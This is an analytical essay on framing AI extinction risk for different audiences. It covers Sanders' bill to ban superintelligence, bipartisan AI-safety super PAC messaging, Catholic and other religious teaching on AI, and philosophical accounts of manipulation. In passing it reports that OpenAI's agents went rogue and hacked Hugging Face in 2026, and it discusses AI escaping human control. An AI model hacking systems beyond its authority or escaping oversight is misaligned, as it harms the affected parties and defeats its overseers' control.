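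A public that owned half of these companies could slow them down, but it would have a financial reason not to. If a ban on superintelligence halved the companies' value, the yearly payment would fall from about $1,000 to about $500. Sanders wrote that the benefits to Americans would grow as the companies grew.

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Sanders put loss of control first. In his letter of 10 August 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, he wrote about AI systems escaping control and scientists using AI to create new viruses, and did not mention jobs or inequality. He quoted each company's earlier promise to pause or stop if it could not proceed safely, and asked all three to keep their word. This was an appeal to honesty, which is not only a left-wing value.

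In September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but it had little chance of passing a Republican Congress.

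The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, combined the two themes in its promise to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". By then the left and the right were using some of the same arguments. Casar complained that advanced AI was less regulated than a food truck, and Amy Kremer had made nearly the same complaint using a ham sandwich. In October Sanders attacked transhumanism in the Atlantic, as Hawley had done a year earlier, according to the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV.

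At least one conservative writer took the danger the bill addresses more seriously than its remedy. In *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?* (2026), Andrew Chapados retold the story of the rogue agents at length for the Blaze, a conservative outlet, without disputing it. But he objected to the new regulators and suggested that the bill might be "bloated leftism".

### From corporate power to loss of control

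Someone can believe that a few companies hold too much power and still doubt that AI could escape them. To connect the two claims, an advocate needs something like this argument:

1. A few companies decide how fast to develop AI, and outsiders can't easily stop them.
2. These companies gain by moving quickly, even when it is dangerous.
3. Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.
4. A company may therefore build one before anyone can control it.

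Facts about corporate power can show that companies have the freedom and motive to take risks, but not that a superintelligence would be hard to control, which is an engineering question.

The evidence about developers' motives is fairly good. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, a forum post about an article in a socialist magazine, argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so switching it off might be harder than switching off the New York Stock Exchange. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Anthropic employee Samuel Marks as saying that developers who fear extinction keep working because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible developers are racing them. The fear of worse rivals has little to do with profit, and people at a government laboratory racing China would share it.

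Sanders used separate evidence for the claim about engineering, pointing out that the companies admit they do not fully understand their own technology and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. This is good evidence that current safeguards can fail, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, which would be a very different machine and which engineers might understand better by the time it is built.

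An objection to corporate power supports public ownership, higher taxes, privacy laws and protection for workers, even without any claim that humans could lose control of AI. One respondent to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) wrote that the most pressing current risk was unethical corporations, not an evil AI destroying humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists concentrated power and dangerous AI capabilities as separate risks. About 24% of the experts put concentrated power among their top three concerns, and about 22% included dangerous capabilities.

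Some remedies for concentrated power could make loss of control more likely, and vice versa. Breaking up the largest AI companies would spread power but might add competitors to a race, and public ownership would not make a machine easier to control. A superintelligence that always obeyed its owners would solve the control problem but make those owners more powerful than anyone in history. A regulator that could inspect companies and block a dangerous release would help with both problems, so it is probably the easiest policy to defend to progressives who disagree about extinction.

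### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some progressives who distrust AI companies also distrust warnings of extinction. They argue that these warnings draw attention away from people AI already harms, such as those in Harris's examples. Some add that the warnings help the companies. A commentary in Common Dreams argues that when companies report that an AI agent has gone rogue, they also advertise to investors how powerful their technology is.

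*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of the criticism, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from real harms. It replies that the causation probably ran the other way, with ChatGPT attracting investment and rapid development then making people worry about existential risk. But it accepts that executives could distract the public when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

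Hoes and Gilardi tested the criticism in an experiment. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI. This is evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another.

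The experiment can't show what happens in institutions, as the review also notes. Legislators and funders have limited time and money. A committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on facial recognition, even if every voter cares about both. Sanders has kept jobs, ownership and loss of control on his agenda, which suggests that a determined politician can pursue all three, but his letter of August 2026 addressed only one of them.

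Another reply is that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does may worsen other threats to humanity. For example, a government whose citizens no longer believe anything they read might struggle to respond to a pandemic. This argument connects present and future harms better than Harris's did, because it makes a causal claim instead of relying on two meanings of a word. It also gives advocates something true to say to progressives who care mainly about the present.

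### Public First Action's separate committees

Public First Action is a non-profit that campaigns in both parties for AI safety rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded it to oppose Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants lighter regulation. Leading the Future's donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

Public First Action funds three super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced the money through federal filings. The Democratic side got more than twice as much as the Republican side. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, received $15.4 million, and Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans, received $7.9 million. The third, Public First PAC, passed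 another $4 million to the Democratic committee and $300,000 to the Republican one.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is the largest known donor. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had given $40 million in total, and said that Public First Action could not use the money to influence any election. The published figures are consistent with that restriction. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given $20 million by the end of June. The remaining $60 million or so, from other donors, could easily have covered the $24.3 million that went to the super PACs.

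But a donation for public education can free other money for elections, and Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so outsiders can't check much further. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Molly White, an independent researcher quoted by WYSU (2026), thinks the fight between the two networks mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

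Public First Action and its committees used different language for each party. The table combines Koltai's examples with Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, which covers the first Republican advertisements, and The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, which quotes a spokesman for the group.

| Audience | Message | Value | Policy on technology |
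|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans in Tennessee | Senator Marsha Blackburn protects children online | Care for children | Online safety law for children |
| Republicans in Nebraska | Senator Pete Ricketts would keep AI chips from adversaries such as China | National security | Export controls |
| Republicans in Texas | Support for Carlos De La Cruz, with a favourable view of Trump | Loyalty to Trump | None |
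| Democrats in Texas | Support for Colin Allred, with a critical view of Trump | Opposition to Trump | None |
| Readers of a liberal magazine | A few billionaires should not decide the future of AI and put profit first | Fairness | Public safeguards |

The policies in the table are narrower than the ones Anthropic says it wants. In its statement, Anthropic calls for governments to be able to slow or block AI models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. None of these messages includes a call for voters to support that, or a claim that AI could escape human control.

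The two Texas advertisements may have helped elect people who would vote for AI rules, but they were not appeals about AI risk, because they gave voters no reason to want such rules. Leading the Future's committees used the same method. Koltai found that one committee praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

The elections also provide little evidence about whether tailored messages work, because both sides spent so much that nobody can isolate the effect of any one message. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had written a state law on AI safety. Public First Action's Democratic committee supported him, Leading the Future's opposed him, and he lost.

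Other groups worked for only one party. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that Democrats also put $4 million into advertisements meant to test the power of anxiety about AI in four House races. A group that supports one party doesn't have to reconcile two messages. But if voters come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, Republicans may turn against it, just as Sotala feared liberals would defend AI if conservatives attacked it.

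### When two messages contradict each other

A simple test is whether a speaker could give both messages in one speech without taking anything back. For example, the speaker could tell a mixed audience that chatbots harm children and that China should not get American chips. Both claims can be true, and a single law could deal with both.

Sanders mostly passes this test. His Fox News article, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, opens with jobs and blames "AI oligarchs", as his articles for left-wing readers do. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked Trump and Xi Jinping to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence, and cited the nuclear negotiations between Reagan and Gorbachev. Republicans may especially like that example, but it is consistent with everything else he has said about a ban.

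The Texas advertisements fail this test because one treats support for Trump as a merit and the other as a fault, and no speaker could sincerely hold both views. It may still be true that De La Cruz supports Trump and Allred opposes him, and both men might vote for the same AI law. Public First Action could say that it cares only about a candidate's position on AI, but the advertisements did not tell voters that.

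Agreement on a policy can also hide a conflict over its purpose. Sanders and Anthropic both support export controls, but Sanders wants them to help prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, while Anthropic wants them to keep America ahead. An advocate could use one argument with progressives and the other with conservatives, and both groups would support the same bill. They would disagree once an American company was close to building superintelligence, because the progressives would expect the government to stop it and the conservatives might expect the government to help.

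### How audiences judge a speaker with two messages

Participants in moral reframing experiments usually never learned that there was another version of the message, so these experiments provide little evidence about how people react when they discover that a speaker has told another group something else. Liberals in Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's study associated their own side's language with integrity, which suggests that tailoring does some harm to a speaker's reputation. But those participants were choosing a message to send and weren't asked to judge someone who had sent two different ones.

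Campaigners can't count on each audience seeing only the message meant for it. Koltai found the contradictory advertisements in Google's public archive, and anyone can read the federal filings. The right-wing activist Laura Loomer used such filings in *Anthropic Cash Fueling "Get-Trump" Candidates And Bankrolling Democrat Polling Machine*, which presents donations to the Democratic committee as part of a plot against Trump. Her article shows how an opponent can use one half of a two-party campaign to discredit the other, though we can learn little about ordinary voters from one hostile activist.

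An experiment could measure how much trust a network loses by tailoring its messages to each party. Researchers would show Republicans the advertisement about Ricketts and AI chips, then randomly divide them into three groups. The first would see nothing more, the second would learn that the same network tells Democrats that billionaires should not control AI, and the third would learn that it also attacks Trump. If only the third group lost trust in the network, the contradiction would be the cause. If the second and third groups both lost trust, that would mean people dislike tailoring itself, and even an honest advocate who gave each audience compatible reasons would lose trust.

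## How has AI risk been presented to religious audiences?

Religious leaders who speak about AI from their own traditions have mostly warned that it threatens human dignity, work and truth. Some have also warned about machines that nobody can control, but few have made extinction their main argument. Secular organisations that fear extinction have asked these leaders for help, most visibly at a Vatican meeting in October 2026. These religious ideas give believers reasons to restrain AI companies, but none shows that a superintelligence could kill everyone.

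### What the Vatican teaches

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a long note by two Vatican departments, sets out the Catholic Church's view of AI. Much of it explains how human intelligence differs from a machine's. The rest applies that account to education, false information, privacy, war and other subjects. The note mentions superintelligence only briefly, as a possibility that some people fear could "eclipse the human person" and others welcome.

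The note discusses existential risk under the heading of warfare, on the grounds that machines able to kill on their own are only a small step from machines capable of mass destruction, which could threaten humanity's survival. The Vatican thinks this danger deserves serious attention, but is more concerned that people with bad intentions might misuse AI. This differs from the usual AI risk appeal, in which a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe without being a weapon and without anyone wishing harm.

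Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, has made AI a priority. Two days after his election, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution. According to The Boston Pilot's *Old and new*, he said AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labor".

A year later, Pope Leo devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI. In the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he asks the world to "disarm" AI. According to *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), from the religious news agency RNS, he wants to free AI from military and economic competition and keep it from dominating humanity. He also complains that AI tends to give more power to people who already have money, expertise and data. Sanders makes a similar argument about billionaires, but Leo bases his on Catholic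 social teaching, a tradition that goes back to 1891.

Fear of losing control influenced the encyclical. At its presentation, Leo mentioned "very troubling voices" who had warned him about autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance, according to the St. Louis Review's *Pope Leo XIV says AI must be 'disarmed' for humanity's sake* (2026). In a message that July, reported in The Good Newsroom's *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026), he said accounts of "the loss of human agency in critical areas" had helped prompt him to write the encyclical. Both concerns are about people handing over decisions they ought to make themselves, which can happen even with ordinary software.

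The pope returned to AI on 30 October 2026. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, offered a group of scientists and experts five considerations:

- The future of AI depends on human choices, so people must guide its uses, change them and sometimes refuse them.
- Machines are tools and not persons, and giving them legal rights could hide the people responsible for harm.
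- Humans must keep effective control of decisions about life, liberty and the use of force.
- AI should serve the common good, especially the poor.
- The world needs institutions that can put these principles into practice.

Under the first heading, the pope said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately predict or control. That statement fits the argument of people who warn about superintelligence very well. But none of the five considerations is about extinction, and the only ban he called for was on lethal autonomous weapons. He considered the lack of institutions perhaps the most urgent problem. Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* quotes his request for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". These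 would also help a government that wanted to stop a company from building a superintelligence.

### Evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and Buddhists

Two American evangelicals came closer to the usual AI risk appeal by warning about loss of control. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, pastors who had both advised Donald Trump, sent him an open letter about AI. They wanted rapid progress on tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but not autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. Geoffrey Miller made the same distinction between useful tools and superintelligence at the conservative conference four months later.

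Moore also signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, as did Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The statement's preamble lists several fears, including economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and dignity, and human extinction, so their signatures don't show which of these persuaded them.

Leaders of other faiths have mostly endorsed general ethical principles. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023, and Buddhist leaders were among those who signed in Hiroshima in 2024. Signatories commit to transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The Rome Call does not cover superintelligence, and a company could try to follow all of its principles while building a superintelligent system.

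In the Talmud, an older collection of rabbinic law and stories, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. The man can't answer when Zeira speaks to him, so Zeira realises the man is artificial and orders him back to dust. Later legends describe a golem, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life as a servant. In one version from the Polish town of Chełm, the golem keeps growing until the rabbi becomes afraid and turns it back into clay, which falls on him and crushes him.

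The Chełm legend resembles the case for AI risk more closely than anything in the Vatican's note, because the rabbi waits too long to shut down a golem that has become too strong for him. But the golem kills only one person and the rabbi manages to stop it, whereas advocates fear a machine that could prevent anyone from stopping it.

### What secular advocates ask believers to do

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 statement, also runs a programme that encourages religious groups to express their hopes and fears about AI. The institute and the Pontifical Academy for Life organised the October 2026 meeting in Rome. According to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*, the institute's chairman, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that the Vatican's moral leadership could help steer AI onto a "pro-human path". The computer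 scientist Stuart Russell said that AI developers admit there is a good chance that every human will die if they succeed in building superhuman machines. He wanted the world to stop trying to build such machines and develop systems guaranteed to stay under control.

In these remarks, both men made their case in secular terms and asked the Church to back it with its moral authority. Neither argued from scripture or Catholic doctrine. Whether it is honest for a non-believer to argue from religious premises he doesn't share is a separate question.

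The Catholic speakers kept their own priorities. Vatican News' *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana* reports that Sister Helen Alford, who heads the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, warned about the concentration of technological and economic power. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who chairs the Vatican's commission on AI, wanted to move from ideas to policies and asked who should do what. Leo XIV told the participants that they seemed to share some unease about how AI was developing. He drew most of his five considerations from an encyclical he had published five months earlier, so the meeting probably had little effect on what he said.

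Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also asked for religious help when he spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. RNS reports that he admitted that commercial pressure, international rivalry and personal ambition can conflict with doing the right thing, and that he asked religious communities and others to look closely at AI and "push events in a better direction". Olah was inviting criticism of his own industry, but Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution, which an appearance beside the pope would probably strengthen.

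A bishop who accepts Olah's invitation might press companies to build AI more carefully, whereas one who signs the Future of Life Institute's statement is asking them to stop trying to build superintelligence for now.

### Humans in God's image

Four religious ideas often come up in this debate. Each can support a moral argument about superintelligence, but only if the believer adds a claim about what such a machine would do.

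Genesis teaches that God made humans in his own image. Jews and Christians commonly infer that a person's worth does not depend on talent or usefulness, and Leo makes the same point in his encyclical. It follows that a machine that outperformed people at every task would still have no right to replace or rule them. This is a good answer to anyone who would welcome AI as humanity's successor. But the argument is about what machines have a right to do, so it does not address the danger that they could kill people without any such right, as a virus can.

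The same idea can make the danger seem smaller. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* says that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, because real intelligence involves the whole person, body and soul. A Catholic might conclude that no machine will ever be intelligent enough to be dangerous. But the case for AI risk requires only what the note calls intelligence in the functional sense, the ability to produce the right results. Chess programs beat the best human players without any inner life. An advocate can therefore accept the Church's teaching on the mind and still argue that a machine without a mind could defeat us.

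### Idolatry

The Bible forbids people to worship things they have made. In the same note, the Vatican applies this prohibition to AI and warns that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can seem to speak. People who treat AI as greater than themselves risk making it a substitute for God and becoming enslaved to their own work. According to Rev's *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, a speaker at the presentation of the encyclical said that AI will not save us, just as popes have taught that neither the market nor the nation state will. Miller used the idea of idolatry much more aggressively when he accused AI developers of trying to build a god.

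The argument implies that no one should build a superintelligence in order to depend on it for wisdom, meaning or salvation. This applies to the developers who talk about AI in almost religious terms, but not to an engineer who only wants a superintelligence to design better batteries.

The biblical comparison also has a problem, because idols can do nothing. The psalm that the Vatican quotes mocks them because they have mouths and cannot speak, and the Book of Wisdom calls them dead. The harm comes from the worshipper's foolishness. People who warn of extinction believe that a superintelligence would be able to act and that we might be unable to stop it. The charge of idolatry is therefore a better argument against relying on chatbots for spiritual guidance than against building a dangerous machine.

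### The Tower of Babel

In Genesis 11, people who share one language decide to build a city and a tower that reaches the heavens, so that they can make a name for themselves. God sees that they will now be able to do anything they plan. He confuses their language and scatters them across the earth, and they stop building.

Applied to AI, the story of Babel describes a few ambitious people who are using their technical skill to reach for a power that does not belong to them, and who should stop before someone stops them. One rabbinic retelling, in *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, adds that the builders wept when a brick fell but ignored a man who fell to his death. That version suits an argument that companies care more about progress than about the people it harms.

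But the Tower of Babel never threatens anyone in Genesis. The builders fail because God intervenes, and they all survive. The story condemns pride, but people can act out of pride without endangering anyone's life. The story also doesn't clearly support the policies that advocates want. Some Christians read it as a warning against world government, since God breaks up a united humanity. They could object to an international treaty on AI as strongly as to superintelligence.

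### Stewardship

Genesis also says that God put the first man in a garden "to till it and keep it". Christians and Jews derive from this the duty of stewardship, which means looking after a world that belongs to God. Muslims find a similar idea in the Qur'an, which describes humanity as God's deputy on earth. It also says that God offered a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which were afraid to accept it, and that humans accepted it. A believer could argue that people who have accepted this trust must neither pass it to a machine they cannot control nor risk losing everything that God asked them to protect.

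The stewardship argument comes closest to the case against building superintelligence, because a steward has to consider risk. A trustee who gambles the whole estate does wrong even if he wins. But a believer still needs a reason to think that building superintelligence is that kind of gamble. If the chance of disaster were one in a billion, the duty to care for creation would hardly rule it out.

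Stewardship can also be a reason to build AI. The Vatican says God calls people to develop their abilities in science and technology. In a parable in the Gospel of Matthew, a master punishes a servant who buried his master's money instead of putting it to use. A Christian who expects superintelligence to cure cancer could say that refusing to build it would be poor stewardship. The two sides would then disagree about whether superintelligence is safe, a question theology can't settle.

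### Providence and the end times

A believer may reject the claim that AI could cause human extinction because God would not allow it. After the flood in Genesis, God promises never again to destroy all living creatures by water, and says that seedtime and harvest will continue as long as the earth does. James Inhofe, a Republican senator, cited that second promise in 2012 to argue that humans could not ruin the climate. Believers could use the same verse to dismiss AI risk.

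Advocates can reply that believers can take precautions against AI without giving up faith in providence. Many believers who trust in God also lock their doors and vaccinate their children. In the Gospels, Jesus refuses to throw himself from the temple to see whether angels will catch him, because people should not put God to the test. In a well-known saying, Muhammad advises a man to tie up his camel and then trust in God. *Antiqua et Nova* also treats humanity's self-destruction as a real possibility that people have a duty to prevent. These arguments may persuade believers to take precautions, but someone who is certain that God will preserve humanity can still think extinction impossible.

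Expectations about the end times raise another difficulty. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance to Addressing Global Climate Change* (2013), the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce used survey data from 2007 to study Americans who believe that Jesus will return. After accounting for other characteristics, they found that this belief reduced the probability of strongly supporting government action on climate change by about 12%. They argue that people who expect the world to end have less reason to sacrifice for the distant future. A Pew Research Center survey in 2022 found that 39% of American adults thought humanity was living in the end times. Of these, 51% called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62% of everyone else.

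This may matter less for AI. Many advocates expect superintelligence within years, so the sacrifice they ask for would protect people alive now. But some believers might see a machine that threatens humanity as a fulfilment of prophecy, and think that resisting it is useless or even wrong.

End-times beliefs can also turn someone against regulation. The investor Peter Thiel has argued in lectures that the Antichrist could come to power by frightening people about catastrophe and offering them a world government that promises safety. A listener who accepts this would see a treaty on superintelligence as the danger. Thiel has also attacked Pope Leo in more political terms, saying in June 2026 that the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists", according to *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons* in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that supports the pope.

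Other believers are hopeful about the technology. Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, reports that the head of a Catholic AI company sees problems with AI but thinks it could become one of history's greatest means of spreading the faith. Leo has also said that innovation can be a way to take part in God's creation. These believers may accept limits on superintelligence, but an appeal that treats all AI as an idol will probably lose their support.

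### What happened when churches spoke about climate change

No experiment seems to have tested religious appeals about superintelligence. The closest evidence is on climate change, where religious leaders also took up a warning that had come mostly from scientists.

In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical that called for action on climate change. *The Francis Effect* (2015), by Edward Maibach, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, reports a survey later that year in which 17% of Americans and 35% of American Catholics said his position had influenced their own views. Those figures depend on people knowing what changed their minds, and some may have named the pope because they already agreed with him.

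*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016), by Nan Li and colleagues, reports less encouraging results from surveys of 2,755 Americans, including more than 700 Catholics, conducted before and after the encyclical appeared. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than other liberals, but conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who had heard of it also considered the pope less credible on the subject. Many seem to have resolved the conflict between their church and their political allies by deciding that the pope was speaking outside his competence.

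The survey cannot prove that the encyclical pushed conservatives away, because people who follow the news closely are more likely to hear about an encyclical and also tend to hold more partisan views. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that Catholics of all political opinions would follow the pope.

Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues found a more favourable result in *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change* (2017). They showed some of about 1,200 Americans a photograph of the pope before asking about climate change. Those who saw it were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. They also felt more personal responsibility, and this effect was larger among Republicans than among Democrats. Conservatives may respond well to a religious leader until he recommends something their party opposes. The photograph contained no policy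 to object to, whereas *Laudato Si'* criticised markets and consumer habits at length.

Religious language can also help without a famous messenger. In *A Social Identity Approach to Engaging Christians in the Issue of Climate Change*, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2019) found that American Christians became more likely to see protecting the environment as a religious and moral matter after reading messages that presented it that way. This is a smaller change than coming to support a costly law.

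Religious appeals about AI have one advantage over those about climate change, because Republicans and Democrats still hold similar views on whether AI should remain under human control. A conservative Catholic can agree with the pope about human control without breaking with his party. He may find it harder to agree with the rest of *Magnifica Humanitas*, which combines the warning about control with complaints about inequality and a call for international regulation. Evangelicals have less reason to defer to a pope, so Moore and Rodriguez are more obvious in-group messengers for them.

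## Is it manipulation to argue from the listener's values?

On most philosophical accounts of manipulation, a speaker doesn't manipulate people merely by arguing from their values. He manipulates them if he gives them a reason he knows to be bad, or stirs up a feeling that doesn't fit the facts. Philosophers disagree more about a speaker who gives good reasons without caring whether they are good.

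Suppose a secular advocate wants a congregation to support a ban on superintelligence. He tells its members that building it would break their duty to look after God's creation, an argument he chose even though it would never have persuaded him.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Michael Klenk's newer account defines manipulation by the manipulator's indifference to reasons.

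Moral reframing doesn't bypass listeners' reason, because they have to understand the argument and draw the conclusion, but this doesn't clear an advocate of manipulation. An advertisement that flashed up too quickly for anyone to notice, and still made people buy a drink, would bypass their reason completely, but most of what people call manipulation doesn't. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to attract religious conservatives. His plan works only because the voters can reason. They infer that he is like them and take this as grounds to vote for him.

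Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, instead define online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that manipulators often act openly. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. The congregation can likewise tell that the advocate is appealing to its faith, although his own reasons may be hidden.

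Others think that manipulation damages people's reasoning rather than bypassing it. In another of Gorin's cases, officials frighten the public through a compliant press and then propose a security law that increases their own power. The frightened citizens give safety too much weight and don't examine the law. A speaker who describes human extinction in vivid detail and then passes around a petition may have the same effect, whichever values he appeals to.

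Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as leading people astray. He compares the manipulator to someone moving three levers in another person's mind, for belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. People should attend to what is true and relevant, want what they believe they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting. In one example, Peter, Paul and Mary plan a picnic and Mary has to cancel. Peter has reason to be sad, but Paul dislikes Mary and tries to make Peter angry with her, which he can do without lying.

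On this account, an advocate would manipulate the congregation by saying that demons speak through chatbots if he thought this was nonsense. The argument about God's creation is a harder case. Noggle counts it as manipulation to call someone's attention to beliefs one knows to be false, as Iago does to Othello. An atheist whose argument depends on God having made the world comes close to this. He would be less likely to be manipulating his listeners if he appealed to the duty to protect what others have entrusted to us, which he can accept himself.

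Philosophers who see manipulation as trickery also disagree about whose standards determine whether a belief or emotion is faulty. Noggle's early account uses the speaker's own standards, and *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes it as influencer-centered. Others ask whether the belief or emotion really is faulty. Suppose an advocate terrifies an audience because he sincerely but wrongly believes that superintelligence will arrive next month. The terror is appropriate by his own standards, so he manipulates nobody on Noggle's account, but he may on the other view.

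Pressure can also be a form of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from medical ethics in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but agrees in order to stay on good terms with him. An argument from stewardship doesn't put this kind of pressure on a believer, but a speaker adds it by saying that no true Christian could support superintelligence, because anyone who disagrees then risks her standing in the church.

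On Klenk's account, a speaker manipulates a listener by using some method to make the listener do, think or feel something, while disregarding whether that method shows the listener any reasons to do so. Klenk first called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he changed the name to indifference, because manipulators often plan with great care. He takes from Gorin the example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects those arguments to win her the election. Klenk thinks she is still acting manipulatively.

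Two advocates could therefore give the congregation the same speech, and only one of them would be manipulating it. Suppose one advocate chose the argument because she thinks it gives believers a good reason to oppose superintelligence, while the manipulator chose it because it did best in a poll and would have used a worse argument if that had scored higher. This result is odd, since the listeners get the same reason from both, and it makes more sense as a judgement of the speaker than as a description of what happens to the audience. Klenk accepts that his definition doesn't explain what it is to be manipulated, and he suspects that manipulation in his sense is often permissible, for instance when parents deal with young children.

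Gorin also argues that someone can manipulate another person using only sound arguments. In his most extreme case, a man gives his cousin the best available arguments against God's existence because he wants the inheritance and expects the loss of faith to lead to the cousin's death. The man does something terrible, but the fault seems to lie in his aim rather than in how he argues. An advocate who gives good reasons in order to prevent a catastrophe has no such aim.

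Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill suggests finding the feature that makes an influence look manipulative and asking whether that feature is a problem. This is probably the best way to judge moral reframing, since people who disagree about the definition can still agree about many of the features.

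### Can the stakes excuse it?

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. An advocate who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might use the same reasoning to excuse manipulating an audience.

The excuse is weaker than it looks. The terrorist is trying to kill people, while the advocate's listeners have done nothing wrong. Even if saving lives outweighs the wrong of manipulating someone, an honest method is better if it would work, and advocates seem to have one. In the experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, practical arguments against a technology persuaded about as well as moral ones, and most Americans already want AI kept under human control.

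### How reframing can respect the listener

The advocate's speech to the congregation contains an argument with two premises:

1. People must not gamble with what God has entrusted to them.
2. Building superintelligence would be such a gamble.
3. So people must not build superintelligence.

A believer already accepts the first premise, but she still decides for herself whether to accept the argument. She can check the second premise, which is mostly a factual claim, and reject the argument if she finds it false. She can decide that another duty, such as healing the sick, matters more. Or she can reconsider the first premise and conclude that she believed something slightly different. An advocate who insisted on arguing from his own secular values would be asking her to change her moral outlook before he would discuss AI with her.

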